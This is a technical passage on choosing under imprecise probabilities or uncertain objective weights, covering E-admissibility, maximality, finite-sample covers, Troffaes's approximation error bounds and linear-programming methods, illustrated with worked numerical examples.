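For any finite menu, some finite sample of models gives exactly the right choice set. Under E-admissibility, it is enough to include, for each E-admissible option, one model from M under which that option is optimal. All of these options are then E-admissible on the sample, and no others are, because every sampled model is also in M. A menu of n options therefore needs at most n models, even if M is infinite, non-convex or not closed.

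In the example, the weights 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 are enough when c = 0.55, and 0.3 and 0.7 are enough when c = 0.45. When c = 0.5, the single weight 0.5 is enough, because all three options tie at that weight.

Maximality may need more models. It is enough to include, for each maximal option d and each rival e, a model under which d is worth at least as much as e, which gives at most n(n − 1) models. An option with a witness needs only that one model, because under it the option is worth at least as much as every rival. The extra models are for options without a witness, like C at c = 0.45. C needs one weight at which it does at least as well as A and another at which it does at least as well as B. The weights 0.3 and 0.7 meet these requirements and are also witnesses for B and A, so two models are enough here instead of six.

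For interval dominance, 2n models are enough for n options: for each option, one model that gives it its highest value and one that gives it its lowest. Γ-maximin needs only the n models that give the lowest values. Both counts assume that some model in the full set attains each of these highest and lowest values.

The menu has to be finite for a finite sample of weights to yield every permissible option. Suppose the agent can choose any number x between 0 and 1, and option x scores 1 − (1 − x)² on the first objective and 1 − x² on the second. With weight w on the first objective and 1 − w on the second, the best choice is x = w. If w can take any value from 0.3 to 0.7, every x in that range is permissible, but a sample of ten weights yields at most ten of them.

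An agent that knows which menus it will face can combine the witnesses for each menu into one sample. Under E-admissibility, 300 models are always enough for a hundred menus of three options each, because each menu needs at most three models and a sample that is exact for a menu stays exact when more models from M are added.

### Finding the witnesses

The agent can't use this argument to find an exact sample, because the argument starts with a witness for each admissible option and the agent doesn't yet know which options are admissible.

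A small sample of models can do better than a larger one, though Troffaes hoped that a large enough random sample would give the right choice set. In his example of six bets on a coin, testing three probabilities of heads (0.3, 0.5 and 0.7) is enough to find that set. An agent that instead tests the midpoints of six equal parts of the range from 0.28 to 0.7 misses bet 1, because that bet is best only when the probability is at least 2/3 and the highest midpoint is 0.665. A random sample is likewise more likely to miss an option when a smaller part of the model set supports it.

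One witness proves that an option is permissible, but failing to find a witness doesn't prove that the option is forbidden. Decadt and colleagues give an example with three states and a decision maker whose earlier choices reveal something about her probabilities. Their conditions reduce to these: p₁ is greater than p₃, both p₂ and p₃ are above 0.1, and either p₂ is below 0.2 or p₃ is below 0.3. She now chooses among three options, which have these payoffs in the three states:

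| Option | Payoffs | Value at (0.6, 0.15, 0.25) | Value at (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, −3, 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Second | 1, 1, −2 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Third | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both distributions meet the conditions, so a little arithmetic proves that the first two options are E-admissible. The third is best only if p₂ is at least 1/4 and p₃ is at least 1/3, which contradicts the last condition, so it is forbidden. She could not have proved this by testing distributions, even a million of them. Decadt and colleagues instead solve linear feasibility problems to determine whether any distribution satisfies a list of linear inequalities.

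### No finite sample is exact for every menu

For every finite menu, some finite sample gives the same choice set as the full set of models. Under E-admissibility, however, no single finite sample of an infinite credal set does this for every finite menu, because the sample and the full set are different credal sets, and a theorem shows that any two different credal sets give different choice sets on some menu.

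Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld published a version of the theorem in 2004. Troffaes cites it as covering any two distinct sets, but Seidenfeld and colleagues explain that it covers only convex sets, and they prove the general version. A finite sample of two or more distributions isn't convex, so it requires the general version.

Their proof uses a menu built around a distribution p that is not in the sample. Suppose p gives every state a positive probability, and let p* be the smallest of these probabilities. The menu contains a safe option worth p* in every state and, for each state j, a bet that pays p*/pⱼ in that state and nothing in the others. Under p, each bet is worth exactly p*, so all the options tie. Any other distribution gives some state a higher probability than p does, which makes the bet on that state worth more than p*. The safe option is therefore best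 only under p.

The same construction works for weights on objectives if menus can contain any combination of scores. Suppose the agent has tested many weights between 0.3 and 0.7, but not 0.4. The menu is then A, a version of B that scores only 2/3 on the second objective, and C with c = 0.4. All three are worth 0.4 at w = 0.4. A beats C at higher weights and the weaker version of B beats C at lower weights, so the sampled agent wrongly rejects C. If the missing weight is 0.5, the construction uses the original A and B, with c = 0.5.

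Maximality is easier to preserve with a finite sample than E-admissibility, because it is less sensitive to exactly which models are in the set. Adding mixtures of models to a set doesn't change which options are maximal, so in the example the weights 0.3 and 0.7 give the right maximal options on every menu. With finitely many objectives, or finitely many states and one utility function, a sample is exact for maximality on every menu if and only if every model in M is a mixture of sampled models. If some model isn't, a plane separates it from all the mixtures, and that plane defines a menu of two options on which the sample gives false unanimity. So if M is shaped like a disc, no finite sample is exact for maximality either.

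These menus prove that some error is unavoidable, but it may be small. If the agent skipped the weight 0.4 but tested 0.41, C is worth 0.4 and A is worth 0.41 at the tested weight, so C misses being best by only 0.01. If the closest weight it tested is 0.6, C misses by 0.2.

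## Error bounds when every model has a close neighbour in the sample

If an option is best only under plausible models missing from the sample, it is still close to the best under any sampled model that resembles one of them. An agent can therefore recover it by also accepting options that fall slightly short of the best under some sampled model. The shortfall it must accept depends on how far a plausible model can be from its nearest neighbour in the sample.

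### Near-optimal options

An option's shortfall under a model is the value of the best option minus the option's own value. With utilities scaled from 0 to 1, an option is ε-optimal if its shortfall is at most ε under at least one model. For a model set M, opt(M) denotes the set of E-admissible options and opt^ε(M) the set of ε-optimal options. Raising ε can only add options to opt^ε(M), which equals opt(M) at ε = 0.

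Troffaes measures the shortfall as a fraction of the widest payoff range of any single option on the menu. In the example with two objectives, A scores 1 on one objective and 0 on the other, so the widest range is 1 and his definition agrees with the one above. If each option's payoffs ran from 0.4 to 0.6, the largest shortfall allowed at ε = 0.1 would be 0.02.

If a shortfall is allowed, the models again need a common unit, because multiplying every value under one model by ten also multiplies its shortfalls by ten. An agent with many utility functions therefore has to justify the scale of each one. The choice of zero points still doesn't matter, because adding a constant to every value under a model changes no shortfall.

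With any positive tolerance, it doesn't matter whether a credal set includes its boundary. Troffaes proves that, for finite menus, any option that becomes optimal when we add the boundary is ε-optimal on the original set for every ε above zero. In the three-state example from Schervish and colleagues, the third option's admissibility depended on one missing distribution, but with a tolerance of a millionth, the agent accepts that option whether or not the set includes the distribution.

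### Rounding payoffs and probabilities

In Troffaes's problem, M is a credal set and there may be infinitely many states. A computer can't store a payoff for each of infinitely many states or list infinitely many distributions, so he approximates both.

A finite approximation of the payoffs groups the states into finitely many cells and gives each option one payoff per cell. It has error ε if no payoff changes by more than ε times the range of that option's payoffs. One way to construct it is to divide each option's range into intervals that are each a fraction ε of its length, and to put two states in the same cell if, for every option, their payoffs fall in the same interval. Each option has at most 1 + 1/ε intervals, so a menu of n options needs at most (1 + 1/ε)ⁿ cells.

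For the probabilities, he measures the distance between two distributions by adding up the absolute differences between them over all the cells. A finite set of distributions approximates M with error δ if every distribution in M has a neighbour in the finite set within distance δ, and the reverse also holds. With k cells, he constructs such a set by rounding:

1. Choose a whole number N that is at least k/δ.
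2. Round each probability down to a multiple of 1/N.
3. Add 1/N to as many cells as it takes to bring the total back to 1.

Each probability changes by at most 1/N, so the whole distribution moves by at most k/N ≤ δ. The number of distributions that can result is at most the binomial coefficient "k(1 + 1/δ) choose k − 1".

Next, Troffaes bounds the effect on an option's expected value. Let R be the range of its original payoffs. If we change the payoffs and keep the probabilities, the expected value moves by at most εR. The new payoffs have a range of at most R(1 + 2ε), because the highest and the lowest can each move by εR. Now change the probabilities too. Their changes add up to zero, so subtracting the lowest payoff from all the payoffs makes no difference to the result. What remains of each payoff is at most R(1 + 2ε), so the expected value moves by at most δR(1 + 2ε). In total, the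 error is at most

R(ε + δ(1 + 2ε))

If ε is below 1/2, the same error is at most R′(ε/(1 − 2ε) + δ), where R′ is the range of the rounded payoffs.

The theorem about choice sets follows from this. Suppose an option is best under some distribution in M. When the agent moves to a neighbouring distribution with rounded payoffs, the option's value may fall by the error and a rival's may rise by it, so the option's shortfall is at most twice the error. Moving back has a similar cost. Write M′ for the approximate problem, with both payoffs and probabilities rounded. Then for any starting tolerance γ,

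opt^γ(M) ⊆ opt^α(M′), where α = γ/(1 − 2ε) + 2(ε/(1 − 2ε) + δ)

opt^γ(M′) ⊆ opt^β(M), where β = γ(1 + 2ε) + 2(ε + δ(1 + 2ε))

When ε and δ are small, we can ignore their products, which gives a simpler chain:

opt(M) ⊆ opt^{2(ε+δ)}(M′) ⊆ opt^{4(ε+δ)}(M)

An agent that solves the approximate problem with tolerance 2(ε + δ) keeps every truly optimal option. Any other option it keeps is within 4(ε + δ) of the best under some distribution in M. Troffaes recommends this tolerance for practical use.

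At ε = δ = 0.01, the simplification gives tolerances of 0.04 and 0.08, close to the exact values of 0.0404 and 0.0816. At ε = δ = 0.1, it gives 0.4 and 0.8, while the exact values are 0.45 and 0.98. On a scale from 0 to 1, requiring a shortfall of at most 0.98 excludes almost nothing.

Some of this excess comes from the proof. Troffaes subtracts the lowest payoff, but we can subtract the midpoint of the range instead. Every payoff lies within half the range of the midpoint, so this halves the contribution of δ. At ε = δ = 0.1, the agent then needs a tolerance of only 0.35. If it still uses 0.4, every action it keeps is within 0.8 of the best, so the simplified chain is correct for these numbers.

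### Sampling from the model set itself

Suppose that the agent calculates every expected value exactly and takes its sample S from M. The sample is a δ-cover if every model in M has a neighbour in S such that each entry of their value vectors differs by at most δ. This δ limits the change in each option's value, whereas Troffaes's δ limits the total change in probabilities.

Let d be best under a model m, and let s be m's neighbour in the sample. For every rival e,

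Eₛ(e) ≤ Eₘ(e) + δ ≤ Eₘ(d) + δ ≤ Eₛ(d) + 2δ

So d falls short by at most 2δ under s. And since s belongs to M, any option that is within 2δ of the best under s is also 2δ-optimal on M. This gives

opt(M) ⊆ opt^{2δ}(S) ⊆ opt^{2δ}(M)

Troffaes needs twice the tolerance in the last set because his approximating distributions may lie outside M, so the agent has to move back to a neighbour inside M. A sample drawn from M avoids the doubling. The argument also works when M isn't convex and when beliefs and values both vary.

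In general, we can't replace 2δ with anything smaller. Suppose the only plausible weights are 0.5 and 0.6, the menu is {A, B}, and the agent tests only 0.6. The options tie at 0.5, so B is admissible. At 0.6, A is worth 0.6 and B is worth 0.4, so the agent needs the full tolerance of 2δ = 0.2 to keep B.

We can also use a cover to prove that an option is forbidden, because every option outside opt^{2δ}(S) is forbidden. The only undecided options are those in opt^{2δ}(S) that are not best under any sampled model.

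In the three-state example from Decadt and colleagues, the third option is always worth 0 and is forbidden. The other two are worth 1 − 4p₂ and 1 − 3p₃, and at least one of these is more than 0.1 under every plausible distribution. The agent can divide the range of p₂, from 0.1 to 0.8, into 28 equal intervals and the range of p₃, from 0.1 to 0.45, into 11, then test one plausible distribution from each combination of intervals that contains any. Neither value changes by more than 0.1 within a combination. So if the third option were best under some plausible distribution, it would be within 0.1 of the best option under the tested distribution from the same combination. But it is more than 0.1 below the best option under every tested distribution, so at most 308 distributions are enough to prove that it is never best, provided the agent knows that they form a cover.

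Even without a tolerance, a cover limits what the agent can lose. For any plausible model m, the option that is best under its neighbour s in the sample is within 2δ of the best under m, by the same argument with m and s exchanged. So although opt(S) may omit admissible options, it contains a good option for every plausible model. Wang (2026), in *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models*, relies on a similar fact. Wang's learner must handle any weighting of its objectives, so it rounds the requested weighting to a member of a finite cover and returns a policy it estimates to be best for that member.

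### The bound in the two-objective example

Let the plausible weights again run from 0.3 to 0.7, and let S contain 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7. No plausible weight is more than 0.1 from one of these, and the values of A and B change by exactly as much as w does. So δ = 0.1 and the tolerance is 0.2. (The weights 0.4 and 0.6 would be a cover on their own.)

| Weight w | Better of A and B | C's shortfall at c = 0.55 | C's shortfall at c = 0.45 |
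|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 (not sampled) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

At c = 0.55, the agent misses C without a tolerance because A or B is better at all four sampled weights. With a tolerance of 0.2, the agent includes C because it falls short of the best action by only 0.05 at weights 0.4 and 0.6.

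At c = 0.45, C isn't admissible, but the agent accepts it because its shortfall at w = 0.4 is 0.15. This mistake is smaller than the bound allows, since C is 0.05 short of the best at w = 0.5 and the bound guarantees only that it is within 0.2 at some w.

The agent can avoid this mistake by giving each option its own tolerance. C has the same value under every model, so moving to a neighbouring weight changes the gap between C and a rival by at most 0.1. The gap between A and B can change by 0.2, because one gains what the other loses. A tolerance of 0.1 is therefore enough for C, and with it the agent correctly keeps C at c = 0.55 and rejects it at c = 0.45. In general, an option's tolerance only has to be as large as the greatest change in the gap between it and any rival, which is never more than 2δ.

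The same method works for the medal example, even though its set of value vectors is curved. The value vector there is (p, u, pu), and both p and u run from 0.2 to 0.8. Letting p and u each take the values 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 gives nine models. Moving any plausible p and u to the nearest of these values changes each by at most 0.1 and their product by at most 0.15, as when 0.8 × 0.8 becomes 0.7 × 0.7. The nine models are therefore a cover with δ = 0.15.

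### The cost of covering every distribution

Troffaes's bounds on the size of the approximation are discouragingly large. With two options and ε = 0.1, there may be 11² = 121 cells, and at δ = 0.1 his formula gives a bound of about 10¹⁷⁴ distributions. The closest entry in his table, for 125 cells, is about 10¹⁷⁹. With four options and the same ε, there may be 14,641 cells, and the closest entry in his table has more than 22,000 digits.

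The bound depends much more on the number of cells than on the precision of the probabilities, so it helps to round the payoffs coarsely and the probabilities finely. For two options and a total error ε + δ of 0.2, choosing ε = 0.15 lowers the bound to roughly 10¹⁰⁰, while choosing ε = 0.05 raises it to roughly 10⁵⁶⁶.

Troffaes calls the result "quite depressing", but stresses that these are upper bounds under very weak assumptions and that only extreme cases reach them. For maximality, he shows that it is enough to approximate the extreme points of the credal set, and there may be far fewer of these.

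The numbers are less extreme for an agent that is uncertain only about the weights on k objectives. It can calculate each option's expected score on each objective first, so it doesn't have to divide the states into cells, and ε is zero. Reading k as the number of objectives, the bounds on the number of weight vectors are:

| Objectives | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,024 | 13,244 (about 10^4.1) |
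| 8 | 74 million | 6.3 billion (about 10^9.8) |

Here δ is Troffaes's distance, which adds up the changes in all the weights. By the midpoint argument, an option's value changes by at most half of δ, so the δ = 0.2 column is enough to keep every value within 0.1. If each model takes a second to evaluate, four objectives are then manageable, but eight would take more than two years. Going from four objectives to eight at δ = 0.1 multiplies the bound by about 480,000, while halving δ with four objectives multiplies it by only about seven.

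Keeping every weight accurate is wasteful when there are many objectives, because only the values of the options need to be accurate. Wang constructs a cover that takes advantage of this. Applied to a menu of n options, the argument is:

1. Take any weight vector and draw q objectives at random, with the weights as probabilities. Average the scores that the drawn objectives give to each option.
2. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent draws is likely to be from its mean, all n averages are within δ of the true values with probability at least 1/2, provided q is at least ln(4n)/(2δ²).
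3. An event with positive probability must be possible, so some list of q objectives has averages that close to the true values.

Averaging q objectives is the same as using weights that are multiples of 1/q. Wang's cover is therefore the same kind of grid as Troffaes's, but q doesn't depend on the number of objectives. With three options and δ = 0.1, multiples of 1/125 are always enough. For the same accuracy in the values, Troffaes's rounding uses multiples of 1/(5k), where k is the number of objectives, which is finer once there are more than 25 objectives. But Wang's grid still has an enormous number of points for a hundred objectives.

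### Covering the value vectors of one menu

A much smaller cover exists if the agent faces only one menu. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, so every value vector lies in a unit cube with n dimensions, one for each option. Cutting each side of the cube into ⌈1/δ⌉ equal intervals (the brackets mean rounding up) divides it into ⌈1/δ⌉ⁿ boxes. Choosing one model from M for each box that contains a value vector gives a δ-cover, because value vectors in the same box differ by at most δ in each entry.

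With two options and δ = 0.1, a sample of at most 100 models is enough, compared with 10¹⁷⁴ distributions over 121 cells. With three options, at most 1,000 models are enough. These limits don't depend on the number of states or objectives.

However, this argument doesn't provide a way to choose the models. The agent has to find out which boxes contain a value vector and then find a model for each of them. This may be impractical if each evaluation takes a long simulation. If M is a credal set defined by linear constraints, the agent can check each box by solving a linear feasibility problem. But it could then also look for witnesses directly, by solving one such problem for each option, and get the exact answer.

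Troffaes's grid doesn't depend on the payoffs once the states are grouped into cells, so an agent could list the grid points before calculating any expected value. The agent would still have to check which points are near M. A cover of all the weight vectors on a fixed set of objectives also works for every menu, but a cover of value vectors may fail when the agent faces a new option.

### An infinite menu

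A tolerance can be useful even when no finite sample gives the exact choice set. Suppose the agent can choose any number x from 0 to 1, and that its plausible utility functions are

u(x) = −(x − θ)², for every θ from 0 to 1

This utility runs from −1 to 0, and adding 1 puts it on the usual scale. Each model θ has its own best choice, x = θ, so a finite sample always misses some admissible options, as in the earlier example of an infinite menu.

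*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) covers an interval to within a distance ε by dividing it into equal parts no wider than 2ε and taking their midpoints. For the interval from 0 to 1 and a distance of 0.1, the midpoints are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Every x is within 0.1 of one of these, so its shortfall under that model is at most 0.1² = 0.01. With a tolerance of 0.01, the agent recovers the whole menu from five models.

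The general bound is much weaker here. When θ moves from 0 to 0.1, the utility of x = 1 rises from −1 to −0.81, so the five models are a cover only with δ = 0.19, and the bound gives a tolerance of 0.38. This allows for one option gaining as much utility as another loses. But the options that gain most from a change in θ are far from the best option, and their utility stays well below it. Near the best option the utility function is almost flat, so halving the distance between the sampled models divides the necessary tolerance by four, but only roughly halves the general bound.

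The tolerance does not always add inadmissible choices. If θ runs only from 0.3 to 0.7, the admissible choices are the numbers in that range. An agent that samples 0.4 and 0.6 and allows a shortfall of 0.01 accepts exactly those numbers.

Some infinite menus have no finite cover with a useful δ. Suppose there are infinitely many states, each with a bet that pays 1 in that state and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that, for each state, the agent has a plausible model in which that state is certain. Any two of these models differ by 1 in the value of some bet, so no finite sample can be a cover with δ below 1/2.

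### Bounds on lowest expected values

Other research bounds the error in an option's lowest expected value instead of the error in the choice set. A lower prevision is a function that gives the lowest expected value of any gamble (a list of payoffs for the states) over a credal set. Škulj (2018), in *Errors bounds for finite approximations of coherent lower previsions*, supposes that we know these lowest values for only finitely many gambles and calculates the largest possible error for the others.

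Many credal sets may fit the known values. The largest of them, known as the natural extension, contains every distribution that gives each known gamble at least its known lowest value. Škulj proves that the greatest possible disagreement always occurs between the natural extension and some other credal set that fits. For a new gamble h, the bound comes from these steps:

1. Some distribution in the true credal set must give a known gamble its lowest value. So the true set must touch the face of the natural extension on which that gamble has its lowest value.
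2. The true lowest value of h therefore can't be more than the highest value of h on that face.
3. This holds for every known gamble. Take the smallest of these highest values, and subtract the lowest value of h over the natural extension.

Some credal set that fits the known values reaches this bound, so we can't improve it without more information. The error can be large. Suppose there are three states, and all we know is that the lowest probability of each is zero. The natural extension contains every distribution, but the true credal set might contain only those that give the first state probability zero. A bet that pays 0 if the first state occurs and 1 otherwise has a lowest expected value of 0 over the natural extension and 1 over the smaller set.

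Škulj finds the largest error over all gambles by solving quadratic programs for pairs of extreme points. He divides each error by the Euclidean length of the gamble's payoff vector. The largest error can then be much smaller than the distance between the points. For one pair in his worked example, the distance is 0.319 but the error is at most 0.209, because few gambles have their lowest value at the extreme point in question. The number of quadratic programs grows quickly with the number of states. In tests on ten random lower probabilities for each number of states, the average rose from about 12 with three states to about 587,000 with seven.

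We can convert such a bound into one on choice sets if the true and approximate credal sets are convex and closed. Suppose their lowest expected values differ by at most δ for every gamble with payoffs between 0 and 1. Then every distribution in either set has a neighbour in the other under which the expected value of each such gamble differs by at most δ. If some distribution P had no such neighbour, a plane would separate the other set from the distributions close to P. That plane would define a gamble whose lowest expected value over the other set was more than δ above its expected value under P, which contradicts the assumption. The natural extension contains the true set, so an agent that uses it never misses an admissible option, and every option it accepts is 2δ-optimal on the true set.

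Škulj's figure is the error divided by the Euclidean length of the payoff vector, so we have to multiply by that length to use it here. Subtracting 1/2 from every payoff leaves the error unchanged and makes the length at most half the square root of the number of states. With three states, an error of 0.2 on Škulj's scale gives δ = 0.17 and a tolerance of about 0.35.

This conversion doesn't work for a finite sample of models, because the sample isn't convex. In the two-objective example, the weights 0.3 and 0.7 give the right lowest value for every option, so the error in lowest values is zero. But at c = 0.55, C's value is 0.15 below the best option's at both weights, although C is admissible on the full set. So an agent that has checked only the lowest values can't conclude that it has the right E-admissible options.

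Another approach replaces a complicated credal set with a simpler convex one. An inner approximation lies inside the original set and an outer approximation contains it. A common choice is a set defined by 2-monotone lower probabilities, which satisfy

P(A or B) + P(A and B) ≥ P(A) + P(B)

for any two events, where P is the lowest probability of an event. Such sets have extreme points that are easy to list. They also make it easy to calculate the lowest value of a gamble with payoffs between 0 and 1. For each threshold t between 0 and 1, find the lowest probability that the payoff is at least t, and then average these probabilities over all the thresholds.

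For any other credal set, this average may be too low but never too high. So if a 2-monotone inner approximation raises each event's lowest probability by at most δ, it also raises each such gamble's lowest value by at most δ. If the original set is closed and convex, then by the conversion above, every admissible option is 2δ-optimal on the inner approximation. For example, if no event's lowest probability rises by more than 0.02, a tolerance of 0.04 is enough.

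An agent can determine the exact choice set without a tolerance by using an inner and an outer approximation together. Since adding models never removes an E-admissible option, the true choice set lies between the inner set's and the outer set's. Suppose the agent approximates the weights from 0.3 to 0.7 by an inner interval from 0.35 to 0.65 and an outer interval from 0.25 to 0.75. At c = 0.45, A and B are E-admissible under both intervals and C under neither, so the true choice set contains exactly A and B. At c = 0.72, only C is E-admissible under the inner interval, but all three options are under the outer one, so A and B remain undecided. An outer interval from 0.29 to 0.71 would be narrow enough to rule them out.

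## Exact answers from extreme models and linear programs

An agent can calculate its exact choice set without sampling if a short list of linear inequalities describes its plausible models. For example, it might believe that cost matters at least as much as noise, and that no objective deserves more than half of the total weight. These conditions define a polytope, a region with flat sides that contains infinitely many weights but has finitely many corners. The agent only has to check the corners to find the maximal options, and it has to solve one small optimisation problem per option to find the E-admissible ones.

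### Corners are enough for maximality

As Troffaes notes, replacing M with its convex hull (the set of all mixtures of its members) never changes which options are maximal. Under any mixture, e's lead over d is a weighted average of its leads under the models in the mixture, so if e beats d under every model in M, it also beats d under every mixture. For example, if e beats d by 0.1 under one model and by 0.3 under another, it beats d by 0.2 under an equal mixture of the two.

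The agent can also use this fact to discard models. An extreme point of a convex set is a member that isn't a mixture of other members, like the corner of a square. If there are finitely many states and objectives and M is closed, every model in M is a mixture of extreme points, so the agent can ignore the rest. In the two-objective example, the extreme weights 0.3 and 0.7 are enough to find every maximal option. Γ-maximin and interval dominance also depend only on the extreme points, because each option's lowest and highest values occur there.

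Using only the extreme points can save a lot of work. If every distribution over 121 cells is plausible, the extreme points are the 121 distributions that make one cell certain, whereas the grid that Troffaes uses for E-admissibility could need 10¹⁷⁴ distributions. But some polytopes that are easy to describe have many extreme points. If 20 objectives have weights that sum to 1, and each weight can be anything from 0 to 0.1, every extreme point gives ten objectives a weight of 0.1 and the others 0, so there are 184,756 extreme points.

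### Troffaes's theorem for extreme points

A set with a curved boundary, such as a disc, has infinitely many extreme points, so an agent can't check them all. Theorem 11 in Troffaes shows that approximating them is enough. It starts from the closure of the convex hull of M, meaning the hull together with its boundary. Suppose that a finite set M′ approximates the extreme points of this closure with error δ, and that the rounded payoffs have error ε, which must be below 1/2. Let max^γ(M) contain the options that fall short of each rival by at most γ under some model in M, where the model can differ between rivals. Then for every γ ≥ 0 and every η > 0,

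max^γ(M) ⊆ max^{α+η}(M′)

max^γ(M′) ⊆ max^{β+η}(M)

Here α and β are the same tolerances as in his theorem for E-admissibility. For small errors, the two inclusions again simplify to

max(M) ⊆ max^{2(ε+δ)}(M′) ⊆ max^{4(ε+δ)}(M)

The improvement is that M′ only has to approximate the extreme points, while for E-admissibility it has to approximate every distribution in M.

The theorem needs the extra η because the extreme points may not belong to M. Suppose the agent accepts every weight strictly between 0.3 and 0.7, and let c = 0.3. A is then always worth more than C, so C isn't maximal. But the extreme points of the closure are 0.3, where C ties with A, and 0.7, where C ties with B, so an agent that tests them keeps C. The error is tiny, since C is only 0.001 worse than A at w = 0.301. Troffaes proves that the options that are maximal on the closure are exactly those that are maximal on M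 with every positive tolerance. We can therefore drop η from the first inclusion, because a finite set M′ is already closed, and from the second whenever M is closed.

### Extreme models can miss E-admissible options

Testing only the extreme points can miss E-admissible actions. At c = 0.55, for example, C is best when w is between 0.45 and 0.55, but not at the extreme points 0.3 and 0.7.

The difference comes from the number of rivals that an option has to match under the same model. C's lead over A alone is a linear function of w, and so is its lead over B, and a linear function is always highest at an extreme point. E-admissibility depends on the smaller of C's two leads, which is

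0.55 − max(w, 1 − w)

This is −0.15 at both extremes and rises to 0.05 in the middle. The minimum of several linear functions can peak anywhere in the polytope.

An example from Kikuti and colleagues shows how easily checking only the corners of the credal set can miss an E-admissible option. There are three states, with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.35, between 0.2 and 0.4, and between 0.35 and 0.65. Three of the five options are E-admissible, with payoffs (9, 7, 1), (0, 5, 8) and (5, 5, 5). The credal set has six corners, and (5, 5, 5) is best at only one of them, (0.35, 0.2, 0.45), where it ties with (9, 7, 1). If the 9 were 9.1, (5, 5, 5) would not be best at any corner, but it would still be best at (0.3, 0.25, 0.45), which is inside the credal set.

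Another finite set of models does settle E-admissibility, but it depends on the menu. In *Minimality and comparison of sets of multi-attribute vectors*, Toffano and Wilson (2022) graph the best available value at each weight vector and consider the region on and above this graph, called its epigraph. They show that when the weights form a polytope, an option is best at some weight vector exactly when it is best at one of the epigraph's extreme points. At c = 0.55, these points are at w = 0.3, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.7. C ties for best at the middle two, so this method finds it.

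The epigraph can have many more corners than the polytope of weights. In tests with 100 random options and three random constraints on the weights, the epigraph had about 11 corners on average with three objectives, compared with 4 for the polytope. With eight objectives, the epigraph had about 4,500 and the polytope had 13.

### One linear program per option

A linear program finds the highest value of a linear expression subject to linear equations and inequalities. Standard software can solve large programs of this kind quickly. To test whether an option d is E-admissible, the agent treats the weights as unknowns and looks for values that satisfy

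- wᵢ ≥ 0 for every objective i, and w₁ + … + wₖ = 1
- each linear inequality that the agent accepts as a limit on the weights
- Σ wᵢ(sᵢ(d) − sᵢ(e)) ≥ 0 for every rival e

Here sᵢ(d) is d's expected score on objective i. The last line requires d to do at least as well as every rival at the same weights, so any solution is a witness for d. If there is no solution, d is not E-admissible. This is a linear feasibility problem. The same problem works for a credal set with one utility function, with probabilities in place of weights and payoffs in place of scores.

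It is useful to add an unknown t, replace the zero in the last line with t, and make t as large as possible. The highest t is d's smallest lead over its rivals at the most favourable weights. For C, the program is

maximise t, subject to c − w ≥ t, c − (1 − w) ≥ t and 0.3 ≤ w ≤ 0.7

At c = 0.55, the first two inequalities require w to be between 0.45 + t and 0.55 − t. The largest possible t is therefore 0.05, at w = 0.5, so C is E-admissible.

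At c = 0.45, w must be at least 0.55 + t and at most 0.45 − t, which is possible only if t is −0.05 or lower. C is therefore not E-admissible. The program also gives the smallest tolerance that would admit C, 0.05.

We can check the second answer without searching through the weights. Averaging the two inequalities removes w and leaves c − 0.5 ≥ t, so t can't be above −0.05 at any weight. The equal shares in the average correspond to a fair coin toss between A and B, which beats C by 0.05. In general, if the highest t is negative, the solution to a companion problem called the dual gives the probabilities for a mixture of rivals that beats d under every plausible model. The agent therefore always gets a proof, either a witness for d or a mixture that beats it.

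E-admissibility can be computed by solving one linear program for each option, without listing the corners of the credal set. Kikuti and colleagues credit Henry Kyburg and Michael Pittarelli with the idea behind this method, which went unused until two groups independently rediscovered it. They observe that earlier work had made E-admissibility seem harder to compute than the other rules, because it doesn't reduce to comparisons between pairs of options.

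A similar program handles a rule between E-admissibility and maximality. In *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities*, Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018) compare an option with each rival under a possibly different distribution, as maximality does, but require any two of these distributions to be within ε of each other, measured by the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. The rule is E-admissibility at ε = 0 and maximality when ε is large enough. If we treat weights in the same way, C at c = 0.45 needs w to be at most 0.45 against A and at least 0.55 against B, so the rule permits C once ε reaches 0.2.

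In their example, two options are maximal but not E-admissible. One is worth 0.4 in both states, and the other is worth 0.6 in the first state and 11/35 in the second. Both have a lowest expected value of 0.4, so Γ-maximin can't choose between them. The new rule permits the second option at ε = 0.2 but rejects the first even at ε = 0.3, which is a reason to prefer the second.

Their linear program replaces the distances between pairs of distributions with a single condition, that the gaps between the highest and lowest probability of each state add up to at most ε. This is equivalent to the definition when there are two states, but can be stricter when there are more. For example, three distributions that each make a different state certain are at distance 2 from one another, but their gaps add up to 3. The program may therefore reject an option that the definition permits.

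### What the programs cost

Kikuti and colleagues measure cost by the number of programs the agent has to solve. For a menu of n options, the counts are:

| Rule | Programs | With 256 options |
|---|---|---|
| E-admissibility | n | 256 |
| Maximality, comparing all pairs | at most n² − n | 65,280 |
| Maximality, after sorting | at most n(n − 1)/2 | 32,640 |
| Interval dominance | 2n − 1 | 511 |

E-admissibility needs fewer programs than maximality, but each one is larger because it contains an inequality for every rival.

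The sorting method comes from *Improving and benchmarking of algorithms for decision making with lower previsions*. The agent picks any distribution in the credal set and ranks the options by their expected utility under it. An option doesn't beat a higher-ranked one under this distribution, so it can't beat it under every distribution. The agent therefore only needs to compare each option with those ranked above it. If only one option is maximal, n − 1 linear programs are enough.

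The agent can also stop each program early, since it only needs to know whether a rival's lowest lead over d is positive. It can stop when the solver finds a distribution under which the lead is negative, because this shows that the rival doesn't beat d under every distribution. It can also stop when the dual gives a positive lower bound on the lead, because this shows that the rival does. The benchmark's solver works on the primal and the dual together, so it can stop for either reason.

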